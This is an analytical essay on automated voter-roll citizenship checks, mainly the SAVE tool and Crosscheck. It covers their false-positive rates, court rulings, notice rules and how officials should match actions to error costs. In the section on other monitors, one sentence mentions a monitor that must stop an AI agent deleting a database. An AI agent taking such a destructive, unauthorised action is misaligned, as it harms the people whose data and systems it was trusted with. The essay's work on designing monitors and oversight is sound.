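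Clustering also weakens the usual remedy of checking a second source. Running SAVE again will return the same outdated entry. A driver's licence file may also be out of date if the voter was still a permanent resident when they last showed documents to the licensing office. Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, acknowledged in an April 2026 letter to USCIS that state licence records sometimes misstate a person's current citizenship, according to the election news outlet Votebeat. When both files are out of date for the same reason, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent records.

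### What the flags turned out to be

SAVE flags a very small share of voters nationally. FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* reports about 10,000 referrals to investigators from 49.5 million registrations checked, or 0.02 percent, citing figures that a USCIS spokesman gave in January 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that as of March the system had helped flag more than 25,000 potential noncitizens, and by May the agency counted over 60 million queries. The Department of Homeland Security had sent more than 20,000 names to its investigative branch, so the later referral rate is closer to 0.03 percent.

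These totals put a rough ceiling on SAVE's false-positive rate. Even if all 25,000 flags were wrong, SAVE would have wrongly flagged only about 0.04 percent of the voters it checked, much lower than the imaginary check's 1 percent error rate.

In October 2025 Texas Secretary of State Jane Nelson announced that SAVE had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens among more than 18 million registered voters, about 0.015 percent, and called the tool a "game changer". The state sent the names to the counties without first comparing them with the files of the Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licences and keeps copies of the citizenship documents people show it. The counties handled the names in very different ways.

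The comparison came months later, after voting rights groups had sued. *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 the state elections director, Christina Adkins, told counties to immediately reinstate anyone they had removed who had already given the department proof of citizenship. Adkins said SAVE had "some inaccurate information", though most of its information matched the department's files.

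In September the state reported that 578 of the flagged voters were citizens (Contreras, 2026, *Texas announces noncitizen voting charges, investigations*). The secretary of state's office had also referred 117 cases of potential noncitizen voting to the attorney general for investigation.

| Outcome by September 2026 | Voters | Share of flags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed as citizens | 578 | 21% |
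| Referred over possible illegal voting | 117 | 4% |
| In neither group | 2,029 | 74% |
| All flags | 2,724 | 100% |

So at least 21 percent of the flags were wrong, and precision was at most 79 percent. If all 2,146 of the other flagged voters were noncitizens, the assumption most favorable to SAVE, then SAVE wrongly flagged about one citizen in 31,000, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.003 percent. That rate is more than 300 times lower than in the worked example, yet more than a fifth of the flags were still wrong because the noncitizens SAVE found made up at most about 0.012 percent of the roll.

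The true precision depends on how many of the 2,029 voters in neither group are citizens. If half were, for example, precision would fall to about 42 percent, but half is an arbitrary figure. There is also no good reason to assume that these voters resemble those whose cases the state has settled. Citizens with a passport copy in a licence file were the easiest to clear, so the remaining voters might include a higher proportion of noncitizens. But they also include citizens with no papers on file and some voters who never answered a notice.

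The 117 referrals concern a narrower claim, that a noncitizen may have voted, and they are suspicions so far. On the day the state released its count, prosecutors announced charges against seven people in Tarrant County after a joint state and federal investigation. Contreras reports those charges as a separate matter, so they don't show that seven SAVE flags led to prosecutions.

Earlier estimates from Texas varied widely. An investigation by ProPublica and the Texas Tribune found that in counties that checked licensing records, more than 5 percent of flagged voters had proved to be citizens. In Potter County, three of nine were citizens, a sample so small that the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent. In Travis County, the investigation counted 11 citizens among 97 flagged voters. The county later said in a filing that the state had previously verified the citizenship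 of 65 of the same 97, according to The Washington Times.

Eleven of 97 is 11 percent, and 65 of 97 is 67 percent. The two counts may apply different standards, with one requiring a document in the voter's file and the other accepting registration through an office where applicants must show one. Either way, a count of confirmed errors is a minimum, and it tends to rise as officials check more flags. An estimate of 5 percent made in early 2026 would have been off by a factor of four by September.

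### The study behind the 22 percent figure

On 7 December 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center released a report on SAVE, based on research by Friedman and Orey, who collected data from election offices. In the four jurisdictions for which they had detailed records, 22 percent of the people flagged turned out to be citizens.

News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) correctly uses flagged individuals as the denominator. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) instead says that SAVE misidentifies at least one in five American voters. Taken literally, that would be more than 3.6 million people in Texas alone. This repeats the mistake in the Crosscheck coverage of reporting a share of one group as a share of another.

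The 22 percent figure may not independently confirm the 21 percent in Texas. According to Nissenbaum's article, hundreds of Americans were wrongly flagged. If they make up 22 percent of the flags, the study covers roughly 900 to 4,500 flags. Texas had 2,724, so if it is one of the four jurisdictions, it could account for most of the flags, and the two percentages would largely be a single finding. Until someone separates the Texas results from the rest, the cautious reading is that one large state had an error rate of at least a fifth and that the study has not shown how far this holds elsewhere.

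The researchers conclude that SAVE performs poorly as the sole test of whether someone is a citizen but is valuable as a first screen. The same was true of Crosscheck's matches, about three-quarters of which were right.

### What 98 percent accuracy measures

USCIS told Congress in spring 2026 that SAVE was 98 percent accurate in 2025, down from 99 percent the year before, and it lowered its target from 99 to 97 percent. That accuracy figure measures how often agency staff verified records correctly in manual reviews, according to The Washington Times.

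It therefore measures one step in the process. Under the older procedure, described by the Brennan Center, an election office that received a "noncitizen" or "unverified" result had to request a manual search of further records before relying on it. The search mattered because 15 to 19 percent of queries before the overhaul needed additional verification, according to a federal audit cited in the Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025). The institute also noted that nobody yet knew how accurate the new Social Security lookups would be.

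The manual step may not cover most voter checks now. The Washington Times reports that staff check a case by hand after SAVE flags someone who claims to be a citizen. The Fair Elections Center, an advocacy group, says Homeland Security documents exempt queries that use a Social Security number from this check. If the exemption still applies, the 98 percent figure describes a review that many flagged voters never receive.

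Even for the cases that staff do review, 98 percent accuracy is compatible with almost any precision. Suppose staff examine 1,000 cases and make 20 mistakes, each time calling a citizen a noncitizen. If the cases include 480 noncitizens, staff label 500 people noncitizens, and 96 percent of those labels are right. If the cases include only five noncitizens, staff label 25 people noncitizens, and 20 percent of those labels are right. Accuracy is 98 percent both times because it also counts the citizens who were correctly cleared.

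When the problem is rare, accuracy is a poor measure of how well a check works. In Texas, a check that flagged nobody would have been right about more than 99.98 percent of voters.

Critics can misuse the error rate too. Multiplying 2 percent by 60 million queries gives 1.2 million wrongly flagged citizens, almost 50 times as many people as SAVE had flagged in total.

Rosemary Jenks, policy director of the Immigration Accountability Project, told The Washington Times that 98 percent was good for a government programme and compared SAVE with E-Verify, which employers use to check new hires. The government reports that E-Verify wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 applicants. At 2 in 1,000, Texas would have wrongly flagged up to 36,000 citizens, and at least nine flags in ten could have been wrong. The same rate may be acceptable for a workplace check, because people without permission to work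 are presumably much more common among new hires than noncitizens are on voter rolls.

### Earlier lists that shrank

Texas had made a much larger mistake of this kind in January 2019, when it announced that about 95,000 registered voters might be noncitizens. It had compared the roll with driver's licence records, and many people on the list had obtained a licence as permanent residents and then naturalised. Within days the state acknowledged that about 25,000 of them had already proved their citizenship. In a settlement that April, it withdrew the list and agreed to flag only people who had shown the licensing office a noncitizen document after registering to vote. That rule addresses the time lag because it doesn't flag people who naturalise and then register.

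Florida's 2012 effort also started from licence records, with about 180,000 names. Officials sent roughly 2,600 of them to the counties, then obtained access to SAVE and cut the list to about 200. They eventually removed 85 people from the rolls. SAVE was more reliable than the licence records in that case because Florida had immigration numbers for the people it looked up, and SAVE was designed for that kind of lookup.

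More recent lists have also shrunk. OPB's *Noncitizen voting remains exceedingly rare, new review finds* (2025) reports that Alabama removed more than 3,000 supposed noncitizens in August 2024, and that a judge stopped the programme after thousands of them proved to be citizens. In Texas, a list of 1,930 "potential noncitizen" voters announced that summer had led to investigations of somewhat more than 100 people a year later.

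Officials can also announce a number without releasing a list that anyone can check. In July 2026 federal officials said that four states had more than 250,000 noncitizens on their rolls, but the states did not know where the numbers came from (Joffe-Block and Parks 2026, *Trump's noncitizen voter data remains a mystery*). The total is about ten times as many names as SAVE had flagged nationwide by March. Either SAVE misses most noncitizens or the larger number is mostly errors, and past lists of this kind make the second explanation more likely.

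First counts can also be too low. Utah first set aside voters whose citizenship it could confirm from licence data, which left 71,314. A SAVE check reduced these to 8,836, and staff then verified all but 486. The 8,836 probably included many people whom SAVE could not classify, so they shouldn't all be counted as flags. The state had confirmed one noncitizen by January 2026 and 27 by May.

### The case for using SAVE

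Those 27 people are part of the case for SAVE. Friedman and Orey credit it with making Utah's audit possible, and the Bipartisan Policy Center had already argued in *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) that states should collect more Social Security numbers, partly so that officials could use SAVE. In *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens* (2026), written for a conservative outlet, Lucas counts at least seven states that identified noncitizens on their rolls in the first half of 2026.

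Some noncitizens end up on the rolls through no fault of their own. The Public Interest Legal Foundation (2025), a conservative legal group, describes how South Dakota used SAVE to correct a licensing-office glitch that had automatically registered noncitizens. Texas officials found that clerks had registered people who had stated on the form that they were not citizens. The foundation argues that finding these registrations protects immigrants, who may not know that they are on the roll. This is a fair point, because a noncitizen who votes risks prison and deportation.

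A SAVE flag is also strong evidence that a voter is a noncitizen. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, its likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Under the generous reading of the Texas figures, in which every unresolved flag is correct and SAVE missed no noncitizens, the ratio is about 31,000. A flag would then raise the odds that a voter is a noncitizen from about 1 in 8,400 to nearly 4 to 1. About one flag in five would still be wrong because, as with Crosscheck's matches, the starting odds are so low.

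Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, thought the return of the expanded SAVE tool might be a small win for the voter rolls but was unlikely to change election administration much. The Supreme Court had just let states resume using the tool, which a lower court had blocked in June. The counts so far fit Richer's view. Louisiana's check, for instance, identified 403 potential noncitizens among 2.96 million voters, and 83 of the 403 had voted at least once since the 1980s.

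The detection rate is still the weakest part of any estimate because almost nobody has investigated the voters whom SAVE cleared. Defenders of SAVE therefore can't show that it finds most registered noncitizens. Its low counts alone also don't prove critics' claim that hardly any exist.

Nelson's letter to USCIS shows how a supporter of SAVE can treat it as one source among several. She called it a "critically important data set" but told the agency that counties had found citizens among the people it flagged. She urged those counties to use every available source before deciding. She also asked the agency to tell Texas whenever it confirmed that someone it had identified as a noncitizen was a citizen. Three months later, her office had received no reply.

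## Choose an action that fits the cost of each error

By the count most favorable to SAVE, 21 percent of the voters it flagged in Texas were citizens. A flag that is right 79 percent of the time justifies rechecking a voter's file, but not arresting the voter. Most of the choices officials face fall between those two. How sure they need to be depends on the harm of acting on a false flag and the harm of ignoring a true one.

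### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that a flag is true, *C*₁ the cost of acting on a false flag, and *C*₂ the cost of doing nothing about a true one. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*₁. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *C*₂. Acting is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *C*₁ < *p* × *C*₂

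which rearranges to

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, and an official should act on any flag that is more likely true than false. If acting wrongly is nine times as bad as wrongly doing nothing, it rises to 9/10. If wrongly doing nothing is nine times as bad as acting wrongly, it falls to 1/10, and the official should act on many flags that are probably false.

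Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same formula for trials, where *C*₁ is the cost of convicting an innocent person and *C*₂ the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

The harm from an error can also vary from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) considers a bank deciding whether to refuse a suspicious card purchase. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in goodwill, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2 percent of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 purchase if the chance of fraud is above 40 percent, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4 percent.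 Similarly, cancelling a voter's registration by mistake does far more damage a week before an election than a year before.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A practice dataset on bank loans assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. To avoid this, *C*₁ and *C*₂ should each measure the difference between acting on a case and leaving that same case alone.

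The rule needs a probability, but software often supplies only a score. Elkan notes that one common family of classifiers ranks cases well but gives probability estimates too close to 0 or 1. Flags with a score of 0.95 might be correct only 70 percent of the time, so an office should set its cut-off based on how often past flags with similar scores were correct.

Officials rarely write down how bad they think each error is, but we can infer it from their decisions. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a medical statistics paper, describes a man who would choose a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. He must think a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, a Texas official who cancels registrations based only on a SAVE flag must think that removing a citizen is at most 3.7 times as bad as leaving a noncitizen on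 the roll. If half of the unresolved flags turn out to belong to citizens, that limit drops to 0.7, so the official must think removing a citizen is the less harmful error.

### What Indiana's rule implied

Among the 2012 Iowa pairs with matching Social Security digits, Indiana's rule of canceling the earlier registration would have impeded about 363 lawful votes for each double vote it prevented. The rule makes sense only if preventing one double vote justifies impeding that many lawful votes. Accepting that tradeoff means acting whenever the probability of a double vote is above 0.27 percent.

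Indiana's rule did not require the digits to match. Without that requirement, the exchange rate rises to about 814 lawful votes, and the implied threshold falls to 0.12 percent.

Some voters whose votes are impeded still manage to vote. If nine in ten affected voters noticed the problem and fixed it in time, the two ratios would drop to about 36 and 81. If double votes were also ten times as common as in Iowa's sample, the ratios would drop to about 4 and 8. Even with both of these assumptions, which are generous to Indiana, using the rule means treating one double vote as worse than several lost lawful votes.

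The rule also helps clear old records from the rolls, since most of the registrations it cancels are out of date. In 9,430 of the Iowa pairs, the voter used only the later registration or one with no known date. But sending a letter and waiting before cancelling would clear those old records too, so this benefit is a weak reason to cancel without asking the voter first.

### Which error is worse?

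Goel and colleagues quote politicians on both sides who count the cost of only one kind of error. Kris Kobach, the Kansas official who promoted Crosscheck, said that one case of voter fraud is too many. A Democratic state representative, arguing against a voter identification law, said that if even one person were disenfranchised, "that will be one person too many". Taken literally, Kobach's position would require officials to cancel any registration they doubted even slightly (a threshold of zero), and the representative's would forbid them to cancel any without absolute proof (a threshold of one).

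Both slogans have serious arguments behind them. An unlawful vote cancels out a lawful one, and the damage can spread if people stop trusting elections. The Supreme Court has expressed concern that perceived fraud drives honest citizens away from voting. Virginia's officials argued in 2024 that leaving suspected noncitizens on the roll could lead them to think they were allowed to vote, when voting would be a crime.

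However, a citizen who is turned away loses a personal right, and no court can restore that vote after the election. Mistakes in citizenship checks also mainly affect naturalised citizens. Monitors may damage public trust too. Goel and colleagues point out that publicising large numbers of matching records, as Crosscheck did, risks convincing people that double voting is common.

An unlawful vote and a missing lawful vote each change the vote margin by one, so it is reasonable to start by treating the two errors as equally serious.

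But a registered person may not vote, and a citizen whose registration is wrongly cancelled may get back on the roll in time. Most of the potential noncitizens that Louisiana identified had no record of voting in any election since the 1980s. Suppose that a registered noncitizen has a 5 percent chance of voting in the next election, a citizen has a 60 percent chance, and half the citizens whose registrations officials wrongly cancel fail to get back on the roll in time. Each wrong cancellation then prevents 0.3 lawful votes on average, while each noncitizen left on the roll adds 0.05 unlawful ones. Someone who considers preventing a lawful vote as bad as allowing an unlawful one should cancel a registration only if the probability that the person is a noncitizen is above 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05), or about 86 percent.

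If voters can restore their registration at the polling place, and only one in twenty fails to do so, a wrong cancellation loses an average of 0.03 votes and the threshold falls to about 38 percent. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that officials can justify acting on somewhat weaker evidence if they make mistakes easier to fix.

### The same flag can lead to six different actions

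An election office can respond to the same flag in at least six ways, listed here roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Action | What it costs a citizen if the flag is wrong | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck other records | Usually nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Notify the voter | Time, worry and a search for documents | The voter's proof settles it |
| Challenge the voter at the polls | Delay, and perhaps a provisional ballot | The voter gives proof then or soon afterwards |
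| Suspend the registration | No vote until the office lifts the suspension | The office can restore everyone at once |
| Cancel the registration | No vote unless the citizen notices in time | The citizen usually has to prove eligibility or register again |
| Refer for prosecution | An investigation, legal bills, possibly an arrest | Dropping the case may not erase it from other agencies' files |

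Timing can change which action does more harm. A suspension just before an election may do more harm than a cancellation a year earlier in a state with same-day registration. Even a letter can do harm. Sofia Minotti, a naturalised citizen in Denton County, Texas, stayed on the roll after she sent in her proof of citizenship, but the request made her feel unfairly singled out.

Having milder actions available also raises the threshold for harsher ones. Consider these costs, in arbitrary units:

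| Action | Cost if citizen | Cost if noncitizen | Expected cost if *p* = 79% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the voter alone | 0 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Send a letter and wait | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Cancel at once | 90 | 0 | 18.9 |

If the official can only cancel or do nothing, a wrongful cancellation is nine times as bad as a missed one, so the official should cancel when the probability is above 90 percent. If the official can also send the letter, that is better than doing nothing above about 11 percent, and cancelling at once is better than the letter only above about 98 percent. An official who compares cancellation only with doing nothing will therefore cancel too readily, because doing nothing is rarely the best alternative.

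This reasoning depends on officials controlling what follows from a flag, and states that use SAVE have only partial control. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, has defended the tool by saying that states decide how to use its results. But he also told a conference that when SAVE flags voters as noncitizens, the agency refers them to Homeland Security for possible criminal investigation, according to The Texas Tribune, which investigated the tool with ProPublica. A state that plans only to send polite letters may therefore trigger the harshest action on the list by uploading its roll.

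### Missouri suspended first, and Texas wrote letters

Missouri and Texas were among the first states to use the expanded SAVE, and they chose different actions. Missouri checked only about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to suspect. In early November 2025, USCIS told Missouri and four other states that some of the people SAVE had identified as noncitizens were citizens, and sent corrected results. Missouri forwarded the corrected lists to its counties, promised to verify them, and told local officials to keep the flagged voters from voting in the meantime.

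The election board in the city of St. Louis did not comply and, on its attorney's advice, left its voters' status unchanged. The secretary of state's office said that state law lets officials change a voter's status during an investigation, but the laws it cited do not directly address citizenship. When a reporter asked the secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether barring people from voting before checking the flags was a problem, he called that a "good point".

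In January the state sent out shorter lists and told clerks to reactivate the voters it had removed from the lists. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 names to 133, so at least 81 percent of the original flags were wrong by the state's account. At that error rate, suspending everyone on the original list makes sense only if leaving a noncitizen able to vote for those two months is more than four times as bad as suspending a citizen.

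Missouri could reply that a suspension is easy to reverse, since it lifted the mistaken ones within about two months without requiring the citizens to prove anything. With the midterm elections a year away, few of these citizens can have missed a chance to vote. But a noncitizen on the list had few chances to vote either, which weakens the case for suspending anyone.

Texas gave its counties gentler instructions. In a letter to the Travis County voter registrar, Secretary of State Jane Nelson wrote that SAVE's results counted as a strong match, but that her office had told counties to treat them as "weak matches". According to The Texas Tribune, a strong match in Texas, such as a confirmed death record, leads straight to cancellation. After a weak match, the county has to investigate and notify any voter whose citizenship it can't confirm. A voter who doesn't answer within 30 days loses the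 registration.

Because of the 30-day limit, a cautious instruction led to many cancellations. Denton County had 84 flagged voters. Twelve proved they were citizens, and another 14 had said on their registration forms that they were not, so clerks had registered them by mistake. The county cancelled the registrations of the other 58 because they did not reply or the post office returned the letter. The election administrator, Frank Phillips, said he was following the state's instructions but suspected that most of the flagged voters were citizens.

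Some counties were more cautious. A clerk in Anderson County said she gave voters many chances before removing anyone. Officials in Travis County were reluctant to send any letters after learning that some of their flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the licensing department.

Neither state began with the mildest action, which was to recheck its own records. Missouri suspended voters, then rechecked the flags and planned to send letters afterwards. Texas sent letters and cancelled registrations before it compared the names with its licensing files. Those files were an obvious place to look, since 59 of the 109 voters flagged in Collin County had registered through the licensing department, which requires proof of citizenship. Nelson's spokeswoman said the office hadn't reviewed the flags because it is not an investigative agency. When Travis County asked the licensing department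 for help, the department declined, citing state law.

In Texas, if a county cancels a voter's registration and the voter later proves citizenship, the county must restore the registration immediately, even at the polls on Election Day. This reduces the harm from an error for anyone who brings a passport or naturalisation certificate to the polling place. It may not help a citizen who learns of the cancellation there and has left the papers at home.

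### Notice, waiting and the quiet period

As a minimum protection, the National Voter Registration Act of 1993 (NVRA), which covers 44 states and Washington, D.C., requires states to check with voters before removing them over a suspected move. If postal data suggest that a voter has moved within the same registrar's area, the registrar updates the address and sends a forwardable notice with a prepaid form for correcting mistakes. If the voter seems to have moved elsewhere, the registrar sends a notice asking for confirmation. The state can then remove the voter only if they don't reply and don't vote in two consecutive federal general elections.

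The waiting period reduces the harm of a mistake even if the voter never opens the letter, because they can stay on the roll by voting. However, the waiting period applies only to suspected moves. Texas gives a suspected noncitizen 30 days, while a suspected mover has years.

The Act also requires states to finish any systematic removal programme at least 90 days before a federal election. According to *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* (Lo, 2026), Congress wanted eligible voters to have time to correct mistakes. During this "quiet period", states may still remove people who have died, asked to leave the roll or lost the right to vote. The deadline fits the threshold rule because *C*₁ rises steeply when there is no time left for correction. *C*₂ also rises before an election, since an ineligible person may be about to vote, but officials can deal with that by investigating individual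 cases.

Indiana's rule omitted both the notice and the wait, and in *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking it. Indiana had argued that someone who registers in another state is in effect asking to leave Indiana's roll. The court held that such a request must come from the voter, and that without one the state must send a notice and wait.

Alabama was one of two states that tested the quiet period in 2024, announcing its removal of supposed noncitizens 84 days before the election. Judge Anna Manasco, who stopped the programme, noted that the secretary of state had missed the deadline and had referred everyone on the list to the attorney general for criminal investigation, although thousands of them were citizens. Criminal referral was the state's harshest action, and most of the flags that triggered it were wrong.

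Virginia's governor ordered daily removals of suspected noncitizens on the first day of the quiet period. Federal judges found that this probably broke the law and ordered the state to restore about 1,600 people to the rolls. Virginia objected that restoring them so late would "confuse her voters, overload her election machinery and administrators", as Roll Call's *Supreme Court halts order for Virginia to restore voter registrations* (2024) reports. The federal government replied that the state had, by its own admission, removed eligible citizens and left them little time to fix the problem. The Supreme Court sided with Virginia without giving reasons. The two sides later settled, and a new governor ordered the state to finish such programmes 90 days before an election.

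Virginia's argument has some merit, because late changes strain election offices. But the state created the time pressure by removing people during the quiet period. If lateness alone is enough reason not to restore them to the rolls, then the later a state removes someone, the harder the removal is to undo.

Republican officials in Arizona and Ohio now argue that the quiet period doesn't cover noncitizens, and that their removals are individual rather than systematic. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 2025. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear the Arizona case, *RNC v. Mi Familia Vota*. A decision is coming soon, according to News From The States' *US Supreme Court to weigh last-minute purges of suspected noncitizen voters* (2026).

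### The SAVE rulings

A separate lawsuit, *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, challenged the expanded SAVE itself. District Judge Sparkle Sooknanan at first denied the plaintiffs' request to suspend the programme (Sooknanan, 2025), but on 22 June 2026 she ruled it unlawful, citing privacy and the risk of wrongful removals. On 4 September, an appeals court declined to pause her ruling. It pointed to two naturalised citizens whose Social Security records still listed them as noncitizens, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*.

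Three weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court put Sooknanan's ruling on hold while the case continues (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). The majority concluded that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the privacy statutes, because it forbids restrictions on sharing citizenship information with Homeland Security "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority also found that the government would suffer irreparable harm if it could not use the system it thought best for answering states' requests.

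The order concerns whether federal agencies may share the data, so it doesn't establish that a SAVE flag is enough to cancel a registration. The majority wrote that when SAVE can't confirm a voter's citizenship, the state or local agency must contact the voter and ask for proof. It also accepted that a naturalised citizen in Louisiana with an outdated Social Security record probably had the right to sue, because having to take extra steps to avoid harm is an injury. The justices who revived SAVE therefore treated a demand for proof of citizenship as a harm to the voter.

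Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with two colleagues, wrote that the majority "only looks at one side of the scale" (Stella, *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*). Her criticism fits the majority's discussion of harm, which covers what the government would lose from a pause but leaves out what wrongly flagged voters would lose without one. The majority could answer that it asks courts to balance the harms only in close cases, and that it did not find this one close. Jackson may have given too little weight to the government's harm, which she called "nonexistent". Whatever the size of that harm, SAVE has found some ineligible people on the rolls.

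The order had little immediate effect because it came during the quiet period before the November midterms (PBS News, *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database*, 2026). The election law scholar Rick Hasen warned that states could still use SAVE for individual decisions and that "a few bold states might try mass purges" (Hutzler, *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges*, 2026). If the Court narrows the quiet period in the Arizona case, states will be able to make bulk removals when mistakes are hardest to fix.

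### What silence proves

Many of these procedures depend on how officials interpret an unanswered letter. Ohio used to send notices to people who had not voted for two years and cancel their registrations if they neither replied nor voted over the next four years. In *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld this process by five votes to four.

Ohio sent about 1.5 million such notices in 2012, according to Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent. Around 60,000 people replied that they had moved and around 235,000 that they had not, so about four in five of those who answered had not moved. More than a million did not reply. Far fewer than a million Ohioans could plausibly have left their county, so Breyer concluded that a missing reply showed almost nothing about whether someone had moved. Justice Samuel Alito answered for the majority that Congress had made the reply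 card part of the test, reasoning that people who want to vote are unlikely to ignore such a notice, and that the Court had no authority to second-guess that choice. Alito's argument settles what the law allows, but the Ohio figures are still strong evidence that most people ignore these notices.

Silence is evidence that a flag is correct only if correctly flagged people are more likely to stay silent than wrongly flagged people. Its likelihood ratio is the first group's rate of silence divided by the second's. Suppose half of the flagged voters are noncitizens and 95 percent of the noncitizens don't reply. If 70 percent of the citizens also don't reply, the ratio is about 1.4, and silence raises the probability that a voter is a noncitizen from 50 to 58 percent. If only 10 percent of the citizens don't reply, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability rises to about 90 percent.

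Election offices rarely know which of these situations they are in. In Denton County, 12 citizens sent proof of citizenship and the county cancelled 58 registrations. If half the citizens who received a letter responded, 12 of the cancelled registrations belonged to citizens, and if only a quarter responded, 36 did.

The returned letters are even weaker evidence. An undeliverable letter is a decent sign that a voter has moved, but it has almost no bearing on citizenship. Denton County treated it the same as failing to prove citizenship. A reply with a passport copy does prove citizenship, so letters are much more useful for clearing people than for confirming that a flag was correct.

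An office could measure how often citizens ignore its usual letter by sending it to a random sample of voters whose citizenship it has already confirmed. It would promise not to cancel the registration of anyone in the sample. If 60 percent don't reply, the office should stop treating silence as an admission that a voter is not a citizen.

### Rules for other monitors

The same reasoning applies to any monitor whose flags lead to consequential actions. Before switching it on, the operator should list the possible actions, estimate the harm each would do if the flag were false, and compare each one with the next mildest. Checks that place no burden on the flagged person should come first. The operator also needs to know whether the monitor sends its flags to anyone else, because a mild policy achieves little if another organisation acts on them harshly.

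A notice should tell the person why the monitor flagged them and what evidence would show that the flag is wrong. The operator should send it before acting, unless the suspected harm is too urgent to allow a delay, and should use more than one route if the person might miss it. If the person doesn't reply, the case is still unresolved unless the operator has measured how often wrongly flagged people respond.

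The delay before acting should depend on how quickly a real problem would do damage and how long a mistake takes to correct. Election officials can wait through two elections before removing a suspected mover because an outdated registration does little harm. A monitor that guards against an AI agent deleting a database may have less than a second, so it has to act first and explain afterwards. When too little time remains to correct mistakes, the operator should stop acting on flags in bulk and investigate the urgent ones individually.

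A temporary measure makes sense when harm is imminent and the measure would prevent it. It should have an expiry date, after which the person's access returns automatically unless someone has confirmed the flag. Otherwise a suspension can become permanent because nobody reviews it and the operator loses nothing by the delay.

Reversing an action should be at least as fast as taking it. If the operator learns that a flag was false, it should, as Missouri did, reverse the action without waiting for the person to complain. It should also look for other people affected by the same error and send a correction to everyone who received the flag. If the flag has already gone to the police, a correction may come too late to prevent an investigation, which is a good reason to require much stronger evidence before making the referral.

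## Make human review a real check

The clerk who approved Ruth Alvarez's flag saw only the two records the software had compared, so the review could not have caught the error. Many rules for automated monitors require a person to approve each action, assuming that the person will notice mistakes. Election offices have often relied on this kind of review. Some of their reviewers probably stopped hundreds of wrongful removals, and others carried out such removals.

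### Three states and the same kind of match

After Idaho joined Crosscheck in 2014, Ada County, which includes Boise, got a list of 3,243 voters who shared a name and birth date with someone registered in another state. Staff should then have compared middle names and the last four Social Security digits, but the Associated Press reports that they skipped this step. According to a press release in Boise Guardian's *Ada Disenfranchises About 765 Voters By Mistake* (2014), the county wrote to tell the voters that they had registered more recently elsewhere and that it had already cancelled their Idaho registrations.

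Election Law Blog recounts that the list included a former US attorney and a school superintendent, and that voters soon began to call. The county found that 765 of the cancellations, or 24 percent, were wrong and restored them. That error rate is close to the share of false matches in Iowa's Crosscheck lists. Ada County's staff had therefore passed on Crosscheck's errors at about the rate Crosscheck made them, leaving voters to catch them.

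Virginia did make the extra comparison for its 2017 Crosscheck list of about 354,115 records. After checking Social Security digits and other details, staff kept 96,089 as plausible matches. Most of those voters were already inactive, so only 36,697 records led to a letter. The Virginia Department of Elections called Crosscheck data "prone to false positives" and objected to claims that the programme was free, because they left out staff time. ERIC charged Virginia $41,744 that year and identified about as many apparent movers as Crosscheck did.

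The department described only 10.4 percent of the Crosscheck data as usable, so staff had to process nearly ten records for each letter they sent. The figure doesn't measure Crosscheck's precision, because many of the discarded records probably belonged to people who had moved into Virginia, whose old registrations were another state's responsibility.

New Hampshire came close to repeating Ada County's mistake. In September 2017 the state posted Crosscheck matches on an internal website and told local officials to remove the names. State law normally requires officials to send the voter a 30-day letter first, but the instruction allowed the letter only if they had "reason to doubt the validity of the notice of transfer", according to NHPR's *State Sends Mixed Signals to N.H. Towns on Rules for Removing Voters* (2017). David Bates, a Republican legislator who also helped maintain the roll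 in the town of Windham, objected that an official notice had to come from another state or its registrars, and Crosscheck was neither. The state withdrew the instruction the next day.

In Manchester, assistant city clerk JoAnne Ferruolo picked 34 of the city's 859 flagged voters at random and looked up when they had last voted. Fifteen had voted in Manchester after the date on which they had supposedly registered elsewhere. Ferruolo emailed her boss that she did not feel comfortable removing the 859. A candidate for secretary of state obtained the email and published it in a campaign release, which Manchester Ink Link carried.

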